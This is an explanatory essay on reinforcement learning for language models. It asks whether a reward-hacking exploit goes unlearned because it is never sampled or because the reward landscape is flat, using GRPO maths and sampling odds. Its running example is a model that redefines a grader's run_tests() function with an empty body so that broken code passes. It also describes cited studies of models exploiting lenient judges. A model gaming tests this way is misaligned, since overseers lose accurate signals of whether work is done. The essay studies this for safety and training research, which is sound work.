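# What stops reinforcement learning from finding a loophole: unsampled outputs or the shape of parameter space

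## How does policy-gradient training turn sampled outputs into weight changes?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first train large language models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve how well they follow instructions and solve problems in mathematics and code. The score, or reward, comes from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Most of the algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which estimate how a small change in each of the model's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) would change the average reward, then adjust the weights to raise it.

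A reward is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want, so it has loopholes. An output that earns a high reward through a loophole, without doing the intended task, is an exploit. Reward hacking is a model's use of exploits, during or after training. A loophole can also go unused for an entire training run, for reasons that depend on how these algorithms learn.

### A coding task with a faulty grader

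Suppose a model is prompted to write a Python function that finds the longest run of equal numbers in a list. The grader first defines `run_tests()`, which tries the model's function on a few lists and raises an error if any answer is wrong. It then loads the model's program into the same Python session and calls `run_tests()`. The reward is 1 if the call finishes without an error and 0 otherwise.

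Python lets a later definition replace an earlier one of the same name. If the model's program ends with its own `run_tests()` that has an empty body, the grader calls that version. It checks nothing and raises no error, so the program gets a reward of 1 however bad the rest of it is. A correct program without the extra lines gets the same reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking in a similar coding task, where the model can edit `test.py` so that verification always returns True.

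### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each point the network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\theta$ is the set of all the weights. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and −3 become probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses policies of this form in a simplified setting where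 each logit is an adjustable parameter. In a language model, a network computes the logits, and one weight can affect many of them.

The software that runs the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training.

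The probability of a whole output $y$, given prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products of this kind get small quickly. Suppose that, after finishing its solution, the model starts another function with probability 1/100, names it `run_tests` with probability 1/50, and gives it an empty body with probability 1/2. The chance of the exploit is then 1 in 10,000. That is its base rate, the probability that the policy produces it before reinforcement learning starts. (Strictly, one should add up every program that redefines the test function in some way that defeats it, since an exploit has many spellings.)

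### Expected reward and its gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$, the average reward of the policy's outputs, seen as a function of the weights. For a single prompt,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

and the full $J$ averages this over all prompts. A darts player's long-run average score is a fair picture of it. The average depends on stance and grip, nobody can see it directly, and the way to estimate it is to throw some darts.

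With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is the share of outputs that pass the grader. If the model writes a correct program 30% of the time and the exploit 0.01% of the time, $J$ is 0.3001. The exploit adds only 0.0001 to $J$ at this stage, although a model that always wrote it would have a $J$ of 1.

The exact gradient is the list of slopes of $J$, one for each weight, computed over all possible outputs. For a real model nobody can compute it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ different texts of only 50 tokens, and programs are often longer than that. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round the problem. It rests on the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum over all texts into an average over texts drawn from the policy itself:

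$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Averages can be estimated from samples. Drawing $N$ rollouts and averaging over them gives REINFORCE, an estimator that dates from 1992:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x, y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The sampled gradient has one term for each rollout $y_i$ in the batch. In each term, the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes $y_i$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Averaged over more and more batches from the same model, the sampled gradient approaches the exact gradient, but a single batch has no terms for outputs the model could have written but didn't.

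### One training step

*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the basic loop: sample a batch of prompts, generate completions with the current policy, score them, and estimate the gradient. The remaining choice is how much weight to give each score.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a gradient estimated from raw rewards on a small set of rollouts varies from batch to batch, especially when most rewards are 0 or 1. The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from each reward. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the outputs' probabilities always sum to 1 and so can't all rise or fall together. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* reports that, under suitable conditions, the expected reward for the prompt is the baseline that reduces noise most. The reward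 minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout did than usual.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that many developers have used for language models, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, call the de facto standard for training on automatically checkable answers. GRPO draws a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

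$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

If 16 rollouts for the list problem include three correct programs, one that passes by using the exploit, and twelve failures, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The exploit and the three correct programs each get an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If the problem is so hard that only the exploit passes, its advantage more than doubles to +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26.

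Dividing by $\sigma$ causes most of that difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, which would make the lone exploit's advantage 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a passing program in the easier group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the variant also gives less weight to a rare correct answer on a hard problem, which may be the most useful signal in the batch.

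The last part of the step changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat g$$

where $\hat g$ now uses advantages in place of raw rewards, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small number (one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*). When the grader gives an outcome reward, a single score for the finished output, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout. In the exploit's case the lines of the broken solution gain along with the two lines that fooled the grader. The algorithm has no direct information about which lines earned the reward, and only over many rollouts does the difference between useful and useless tokens show up in the averages. A process reward, given for each step of the work, would spread the credit more finely, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for that too.

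GRPO also inherits two limits on updates from PPO. One is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which many recent training set-ups for reasoning leave out. The other is clipping, which applies when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch. It stops the algorithm from pushing up a token once the token's probability has grown by more than a set fraction, say 20%. A token that started at 0.001 then gets no further push from that batch beyond 0.0012, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and made only one update after each round of sampling, so clipping had no effect because the probabilities had not yet moved when the algorithm computed the update.

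### Output space and parameter space

Policy-gradient training samples rollouts from output space, the set of texts the model can write. Each update is then a small move in parameter space, the set of values the model's weights can take. Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, and each point in it is a complete model that gives some probability to every text.

Reward can jump between similar outputs. For example, adding two lines to a program can raise its reward from 0 to 1. But the average reward $J$ changes smoothly with the weights, because a small change in the weights changes each output's probability only slightly. We can therefore picture $J$ as the height of a smooth landscape and training as a walk uphill, though smoothness doesn't guarantee that the walk ends anywhere good.

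One obstacle is a plateau, a region where $J$ rises in some direction but too gently for quick progress. *Ray Interference* (2019) measures plateaus by the slowest progress along a learning curve, excluding its start and end. Half of its simulated runs that began at an expected reward of 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. These runs had no sampling noise.

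Agarwal and colleagues prove that plateaus can be far worse. They consider a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, and a policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every state. For a chain of 1,000 steps, their bound puts the exact gradient below $10^{-119}$, which is nonzero but too small for a computer to use at ordinary precision. A sampled gradient would in practice be exactly zero, because random exploration would essentially never reach the reward.

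The other obstacle is a barrier, a region where $J$ must fall before it can rise, so following the gradient does not lead across it. Similarly, two-finger typists who take up touch-typing get slower for a few weeks before they get faster, and anyone who gives up each change that slows them down will keep typing with two fingers. *BUMP* (2026) defines a measure of this for two models with roughly equal loss, a quantity that training tries to lower and that therefore plays the role of $-J$. The measure is the highest loss along the straight line in parameter space between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss of the two ends. A large result shows that loss rises sharply somewhere on that line. It doesn't rule out a curved path that avoids the rise, and there are many possible paths in billions of dimensions, so a barrier in the strict sense is harder to establish than a bump on a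 line.

### The question in dispute

Suppose a long training run on the coding task ends and the model has never redefined `run_tests()`. One possible explanation is that expected reward is too flat or dips too low somewhere between the starting weights and the weights of a model that uses the exploit. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found this kind of landscape in a 5-by-5 grid world with a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. Even with sampling noise removed entirely, the policies that headed for each reward sat in flat regions with a sharp valley between them, so at least some of the difficulty did not come from poor gradient estimates.

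The rival explanation is that the model never samples an output that uses the exploit. Tang and colleagues describe what happens in GRPO when every rollout for a problem fails. All the rewards equal the group mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however much reward a success would have earned. On this account, the shape of the landscape hardly matters, because the training run never received any information about the exploit. When training fails to find an exploit, the cause could therefore be either that the weights cannot get there or that the output was never sampled.

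## Why does an exploit that is never sampled get no direct gradient?

The sampled gradient has terms only for outputs that the model drew. The effect on a single exploit is easier to see if we first leave out the network and give each complete output $y$ to one prompt its own adjustable logit $z_y$. The policy is then one very large softmax over whole outputs.

### Probability times advantage

Raising one output's logit makes that output more likely and takes probability from all the others:

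$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y')\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y'=y] - \pi(y)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y'=y]$ is 1 when $y'$ is the output whose logit went up and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the rewards and summing over all outputs gives the slope of the expected reward:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)R(y) - \pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')R(y') = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - J\big) = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

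So the exact gradient on an output's logit is the output's probability times its advantage, with $J$ as the baseline. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same product for single actions, with an extra factor for how often the policy reaches a given state. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a proof in a few lines.

In the coding example, $J$ is 0.3001, so a correct program and the exploit both have an advantage of about 0.7. If we treat each kind as a single output, its gradient is its probability times its advantage, which is about 0.21 for the correct program (probability 30%) and 0.00007 for the exploit (probability 0.01%). The 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the probabilities. The exploit's gradient is still positive, so exact gradient ascent would raise its logit from the first step, though slowly.

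### What a batch of rollouts adds up to

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out what one sampled output does to the logits. With learning rate $\eta$, the logit of the output that the model drew changes by $\eta A(1-\pi)$, where $A$ and $\pi$ are that output's advantage and probability. Every other logit changes by $-\eta A$ times its own output's probability. Averaging over $N$ rollouts of the prompt, and leaving out the learning rate, gives the sampled gradient for any output $y$:

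$$\hat g_y = \frac{n_y}{N}\,A(y) - \pi(y)\,\bar A$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of times the model drew $y$, and $\bar A$ is the average advantage in the batch. The reward of $y$ enters through the first term, which is zero if $n_y$ is zero. The second term then depends only on the other outputs' rewards. In GRPO it is also zero, because advantages measured from the group's mean average to zero.

This is compatible with the exact formula because $n_y/N$ averages $\pi(y)$ over many batches, which gives probability times advantage again. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group of 16 in 625 contains the exploit. The exact gradient is the average of a substantial push in that group and no push in the other 624.

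An exploit's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because softmax probabilities have to sum to 1. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes how reinforcing one token lowers the probability of all the others, while penalising it raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have. Neither change depends on the reward the exploit would get.

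Suppose two training runs start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, but only one run's grader has the loophole fixed. Until the model first samples an exploit, both graders return the same scores, so both runs make the same updates and their weights stay identical. The loophole therefore can't influence training before then. This also holds for real networks, even though updates from other outputs may change the exploit's probability through shared weights.

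When a reward is differentiable with respect to the output, its gradient can lead to outputs nobody has tried. For example, if a neural network scores images, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. A program that runs tests on a piece of text provides no such gradient.

### Groups in which every rollout earns the same

GRPO can also produce no gradient from rollouts that the model did sample. This happens when all the rewards in a group equal the same number $c$, because every advantage then has a numerator of $c - c = 0$. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The all-fail groups that Tang and colleagues described are one case, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same happens when every rollout passes. The paper's collapse rate, the share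 of groups with no spread in rewards, was 28–45% for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters training on mathematics. An exploit that passes therefore gets no reinforcement if the other 15 programs in its group pass honestly.

GRPO's baseline gives every rollout in an all-fail group an advantage of zero, but other choices avoid this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a fixed scheme in which a success always has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. This scheme pushes down the probability of every rollout in an all-fail group, which on average raises the chance that a later group will contain a success. He et al. get a similar effect by adding invented reward values to the group's statistics, so that real failures score below the adjusted mean.

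These methods can help the model move away from outputs it has tried, but they can't favour the loophole in particular. The probability that the failures lose goes to all other outputs, including countless failures that the model also hasn't sampled. In the softmax over whole outputs, two very rare unsampled outputs gain by almost the same percentage, whether or not they would pass. I think it therefore overstates what the update contains to say that the model learns about a success it hasn't sampled.

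### The odds of drawing a rare exploit

How likely is a run to contain the exploit at all? Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use the standard formula for the chance of at least one hit in $n$ independent samples, each with probability $p$:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A run with 2,048 rollouts per step and 1,000 steps draws 2,048,000 outputs. The odds below assume that the exploit is available on every prompt and that its probability stays constant.

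| Probability per rollout | Expected hits in the run | Chance of any hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The chance of sampling an exploit drops fairly abruptly as the exploit gets rarer. One with a probability of one in 100,000 is practically certain to turn up, while one with a probability of one in a billion almost never will. These probabilities shift as the model learns, so the figures apply only before training has changed it much.

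The same arithmetic limits what a test before training can rule out. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 samples leaves a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.00037 on the success probability. An exploit with that probability would be expected to appear nearly 750 times in the run above. A developer who samples a few thousand outputs and finds no exploit therefore can't conclude that training won't find one, because training draws far more samples.

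A hit also has to be rewarded, and a grader that is a language model may not reward it every time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as judges, some of which accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,200, belonged to any of 14 families of junk answers. If a judge accepts a particular string half the time, the model is rewarded for that string half as often as it produces it.

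Could a cleverer algorithm get round the wait? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this with a quantity called the coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an output and the probability that the base model gives it. If the best policy always writes the exploit and the base model writes it once in 10 million tries, the ratio is 10 million. (A strong penalty for drifting from the base model makes it smaller, by keeping the best policy close.)

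For a simple class of softmax models, they prove a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with this ratio. The bound applies to any algorithm that accesses the model through sampling. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of outputs that need a score, but in the worst case it must still generate at least as many outputs as the bound requires. The theorem doesn't cover full networks whose weights can all change, so it is only suggestive for large language models.

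### What the first hit is worth

Once the model does draw the exploit, GRPO may reinforce it strongly. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the advantages in terms of the number of successes $n^+$ and failures $n^-$ in the group:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

If only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, as in the coding example. If eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The formula uses only whether each rollout succeeded, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as careful reasoning.

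Wang and colleagues worry about lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random should get about 4 of 16 rollouts right, yet a lone correct guess still receives the full advantage of 3.87. They tried an alternative that gives every success the same advantage, however rare it is. A model with 0.5 billion parameters then averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% under GRPO, and most of the gain was on questions with few possible answers. The extra weight on rare successes therefore seems to affect what a model learns, and to benefit an exploit in the same way as a guess.

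By Li's formula, one hit gives the logit of a rare output almost the full push, since $1-\pi$ is close to 1. Adding $\delta$ to that logit multiplies the output's probability by about $e^\delta$. If a hit adds 0.1, an exploit at 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching even odds takes a total rise of about 11.5, or 115 such hits. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but experiments also suggest that one hit is far from enough. When Lyu and colleagues trained an unmodified starting model against a vulnerable judge, 5 of 76,800 rollouts were junk answers of the kinds they tracked, and exploitation never took off. When they first fine-tuned the model to produce such answers more often, each pattern that took off had already been rewarded in between 234 and 804 responses.

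The large advantage also depends on few other samples passing, since honest programs that pass get the same advantage as the exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's, but it defines success as a reward of 1, however the model obtained it.

Wu and colleagues show that in an idealised version of training, where the model reaches a target success rate while changing as little as possible from its starting point, the probability of every passing output grows by the same factor. In the coding example, honest programs start out 3,000 times more common than the exploit, and that ratio would hold even if the model learned to pass every time. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the whole increase in the success rate would come from the exploit.

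Lyu and colleagues found a difference in this direction. Early in training, their judges accepted roughly a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. They used groups of 8 and a slightly different standard deviation, which makes their advantages a little smaller than the formula above gives. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, a junk answer became common in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, which may account for part of the gap.

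### Three meanings of "never sampled"

If an exploit never appears in a training log, the sampling rules may have made it impossible, it may have been too rare for the number of rollouts, or the run may have missed it by chance.

The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so an output's probability can be exactly zero only because of restrictions around the model. For example, some samplers cut off unlikely tokens before drawing, and most training set-ups limit output length. Lyu and colleagues stopped responses at 1,536 tokens, so their runs couldn't contain a longer exploit. More rollouts from the same model won't produce an exploit while such a restriction excludes it.

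Much more often, I suspect, the probability is positive but too small for the exploit to be sampled within the budget. Wu and colleagues give an example with honest solutions to a set of dice problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems with four attempts at each, 54% with 2,048 attempts and all of them with 8,192. Someone who stopped at four would have thought the model couldn't solve them. An exploit with a similarly small probability has a positive exact gradient, and a larger run could find it.

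Chance matters most when a run is expected to sample the exploit around once. At a probability of 1 in a million, about 13% of runs like the one above would never sample it, though they differ from the other runs only in their random numbers. Chance also affects the timing in runs that do find the loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran each of eight training recipes ten times on coding tasks with known loopholes. They defined hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%.

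A developer with a specific exploit in mind can often tell these cases apart without waiting for the exploit to appear. The model can compute the probability of any text, so the developer can feed it the exploit, apply the sampler's restrictions, and multiply the token probabilities. The result covers only one way of writing the exploit, so the true base rate may be much higher.

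## Is the obstacle the missing sample or the shape of the reward landscape?

Suppose this calculation gives an exploit a probability of one in a million. Most training batches won't contain it, which is a sampling problem. But the exact gradient on the exploit is its probability times its advantage, so even a developer who could compute that gradient without sampling would find a slope of only about one in a million. Rarity makes an exploit hard to sample and also flattens the landscape around it. To find out which effect holds training back, we need cases where only one is present.

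### Fixed data and self-generated data

Supervised learning trains a network on a fixed set of examples labeled with the right answers. Its loss landscapes often have fewer barriers than they seem to. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* cites a 2018 finding by Draxler and colleagues that good solutions which look isolated along a straight line through parameter space can still lie on one connected surface of equal value. Because reinforcement learning adjusts the same kinds of network, one might infer that it also meets few barriers, and that only a failure to sample an exploit can keep it from finding one.

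That inference doesn't work, because a supervised loss averages over the same examples whatever the weights are. If the exploit were one of the labelled answers, every pass through the data would include it. Even if the model gave it a probability $p$ of one in a million, the gradient pushing up its logit would have size $1-p$, almost the largest possible. In reinforcement learning, the weights determine which outputs get graded, so a smooth uphill path to an exploiting model can exist while the run collects no data about it.

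Reinforcement learning also has connectedness results. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) start with the tabular case, where each action in each situation has its own adjustable probability. They assume that the system keeps returning to every situation under every policy. They then prove that if two policies both reach a given level of expected reward, a path connects them along which expected reward never drops below that level.

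For a single prompt, this follows because $J$ is an average of rewards, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. If probability shifts steadily from a model that always writes an honest program to one that always writes the exploit, $J$ moves in a straight line between the two scores, with no dip. The rewards alone therefore can't create a barrier. If there is one, it comes from how a network's weights produce the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues extend their theorem to a class of over-parameterized feed-forward networks, but not to the transformers used as language models.

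The valley in the 5-by-5 grid world may therefore not be a true barrier. The researchers found it on a straight line between two sets of weights, and a route without a dip probably exists elsewhere. Gradient ascent could still miss that route. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a volcano-shaped function. The points above any height form a single connected region, but the gradient is zero at the centre of the crater.

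*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that in certain continuous-control tasks, $J$ can be so jagged that there is no gradient to estimate. This doesn't happen with a language model that writes one text of limited length, because its $J$ is a finite sum of smooth functions.

### What exact gradients guarantee

For tables of logits, theory gives a reassuring answer about where the climb ends. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients approaches the best possible policy as the number of steps goes to infinity. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, add a rate. For a single prompt with one best action $a^*$, their argument rests on this inequality:

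$$\|\nabla J\| \ge \pi(a^*)\,(J^* - J)$$

Here $J^*$ is the highest possible expected reward. The right-hand side is positive whenever $J$ is below $J^*$, so the gradient never vanishes before $J$ reaches the maximum. But the guarantee gets weaker as the best action gets less likely, and this is provably unavoidable. For example, if three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and the policy starts with probability $2\varepsilon$ on the best one, its expected reward is almost one point below the maximum, but its gradient is at most $3\varepsilon$.

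They then bound the remaining gap after $t$ steps by $5/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best action's lowest probability during training. If $c$ is one in a million, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until after five trillion steps. Training can be much faster than this upper bound implies, but a theorem about infinite time guarantees little about a run of 1,000 steps.

The theorems also make an assumption about sampling. For problems with several states, both papers require training to start in every state with positive probability. Mei and colleagues give an example with a set of separate one-step problems, where if training never starts in one of them, the exact gradient on its logits is zero, however good the untried action is. The equivalent for a language model is a loophole that exists only on a kind of prompt missing from the training set.

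Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, explicitly set exploration aside. They assume exact gradients and a simulator whose restarts ensure that every policy visits the important states. Such results can rule out some bad landscapes, but they can't show that sampling is the obstacle, because they assume that sampling isn't a problem.

This may also explain why the grid-world results look worse than the theory would suggest. With exact gradients, about 25% of random starting weights still ended at the poorer reward. The agent always started in the same corner, so the set-up didn't meet the coverage condition, and each run had a finite number of steps.

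### A long delay with nothing missing

Mei and colleagues give a small example in which flatness alone is the obstacle. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The actions could represent an exploit that gets full marks, an honest program that loses a few points for style, and a poor program.

The starting $J$ is 0.149. The push on each logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0085 for the exploit and 0.0376 for the honest program, more than four times as much. The honest program therefore takes over first. As $J$ rises towards 0.9, the exploit's advantage falls to about 0.1, and its probability shrinks before it recovers. The policy takes more than 7,000 steps to leave this corner. If the exploit instead starts at 0.05 and the honest program at 0.01, the policy gets close to the best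 one within 100 steps.

The algorithm uses exact gradients, so no sample can be missing, and its step size is small enough that $J$ never falls. This is a plateau as defined earlier. Even a run that relied on samples would sample the exploit early on, since at a probability of 1% it appears in about one in seven groups of 16. The exploit becomes less likely because a competitor that is almost as good starts out more common.

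Longer tasks can make such delays far worse. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) describes constructed problems in which the delay grows faster than exponentially with task length.

### What a network takes away

In a table, raising one logit doesn't change the others. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so changes that make an exploit more likely on one prompt may lower the reward on another. The two effects can cancel at a point that is not the best policy, and Mei and colleagues' inequality may not hold there. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy.

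Agarwal and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for a related method, natural policy gradient, when the policies can't produce every possible set of probabilities. One part of their bound on the remaining gap shrinks as training goes on. Another part remains and depends on how poorly the policy class fits the values it needs. This error can be multiplied by a mismatch ratio, which compares how often the best policy visits a state with how often training starts there. A poor fit therefore adds more to the bound when training rarely starts in states that the best policy visits often.

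The tabular results therefore don't rule out real barriers in a language model, but they show that long delays can occur without one. A network can have the same plateaus because it also turns logits into probabilities with a softmax.

### One exploit and three objectives

A policy with only two outputs is simple enough to separate flatness from sampling exactly. Let the exploit have a reward of 1 and the other output a reward of 0. A single logit $z$ sets the exploit's probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $J = p$. Now let the logit climb the exact gradient in continuous time, with a unit step size:

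$$\frac{dz}{dt} = w(p)\,\frac{dp}{dz} = w(p)\,p(1-p)$$

The weight $w(p)$ depends on the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the weights for several methods. Maximizing $J$ itself gives $w=1$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Maximizing $\log J$ gives $1/p$, because the slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$.

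With a starting probability of one in a million, $z$ begins at about −13.8 and has to reach 0 for even odds. The times are:

$$T_J = \int_{-13.8}^{0} (2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})\,dz \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$T_{\text{GRPO}} = \int_{-13.8}^{0} (e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2})\,dz \approx 2{,}000$$

$$T_{\log J} = \int_{-13.8}^{0} (1 + e^{z})\,dz \approx 14.8$$

Under plain $J$, the exploit's probability takes half of the million time units to double. Under $\log J$, the logit climbs at an almost constant speed from the start. All three methods favour the same policy in the end, because $J$ and $\log J$ peak at the same place in this example. The plateau is therefore a property of the objective, and a different formula for the same goal can remove it.

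Sampling changes the result. A group of 16 rollouts without the exploit still gives a zero update under plain $J$ and GRPO. The estimator for $\log J$ averages only over successful rollouts, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also sets it to zero when there are none.

The average over many groups also falls far short of the exact gradient. When a group contains a single exploit, GRPO's update toward it is about 3.9 times as large as the plain method's, and the $\log J$ estimator's is 16 times as large. The group size sets these factors, so they can't reach the 1,000 and 1,000,000 that the exact formulas give for such a small $p$. The table compares the exact times with the times for a logit that follows the average update.

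| What training follows | Time with the exact gradient | Time with the average update from groups of 16 | Update from a group with no exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $J$ | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0 |
| $J$ with GRPO's normalization | 2,000 | about 260,000 | 0 |
| $\log J$ | 14.8 | about 62,500 | 0 |

A real run would stand still until the first hit, which takes 62,500 groups on average, and then jump, rather than move at this average speed. Getting close to 14.8 would take groups of about a million rollouts, which would usually contain the exploit anyway. Changing the objective therefore removes the plateau but not the sampling limit.

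### An earlier result on small reward spread

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already found a gap of this kind in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They prove that the exact gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's outputs have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. Optimizers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't fix this, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the batch.

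For linear models in a simplified setting, they also prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the square of that standard deviation. The time supervised training needs grows at most with the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. In the two-output example, the standard deviation starts at 0.001, so one over its square is a million, the same as the time for plain $J$. Supervised training on the exploit would maximize $\log p$, which takes a time of 14.8.

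The paper tested whether poor exploration was the real cause by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. Each network was first trained to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example, then rewarded for a single label, which for some examples was not among those it had learned. In all three set-ups, with images and with text, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. The exact gradient accounts for the reward of every label, so the plateau was enough to stall reinforcement learning even with no samples missing.

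The experiments on ordinary text tasks can't separate the two causes as cleanly. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and a phase of supervised training beforehand raised this to 0.54. Higher learning rates didn't help. But supervised training makes good answers more probable, which both steepens the reward landscape and makes those answers easier to sample. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were very small by current standards.

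### Published changes of objective

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns the $\log J$ idea into a practical method, MaxRL. It changes one line of REINFORCE, dividing by the number of successful rollouts in the group instead of the total number of rollouts. With $N$ rollouts, the average update follows an approximation to $\log J$ with weight $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. Adding rollouts only reduces noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to $\log J$.

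One test of this used ImageNet, an image-classification dataset where supervised training offers an exact comparison. The reward was 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting success rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL improved steadily, and with enough rollouts it closely matched supervised training. Both methods learned from the same kind of sparse success, so the difference came from how much weight each gave it.

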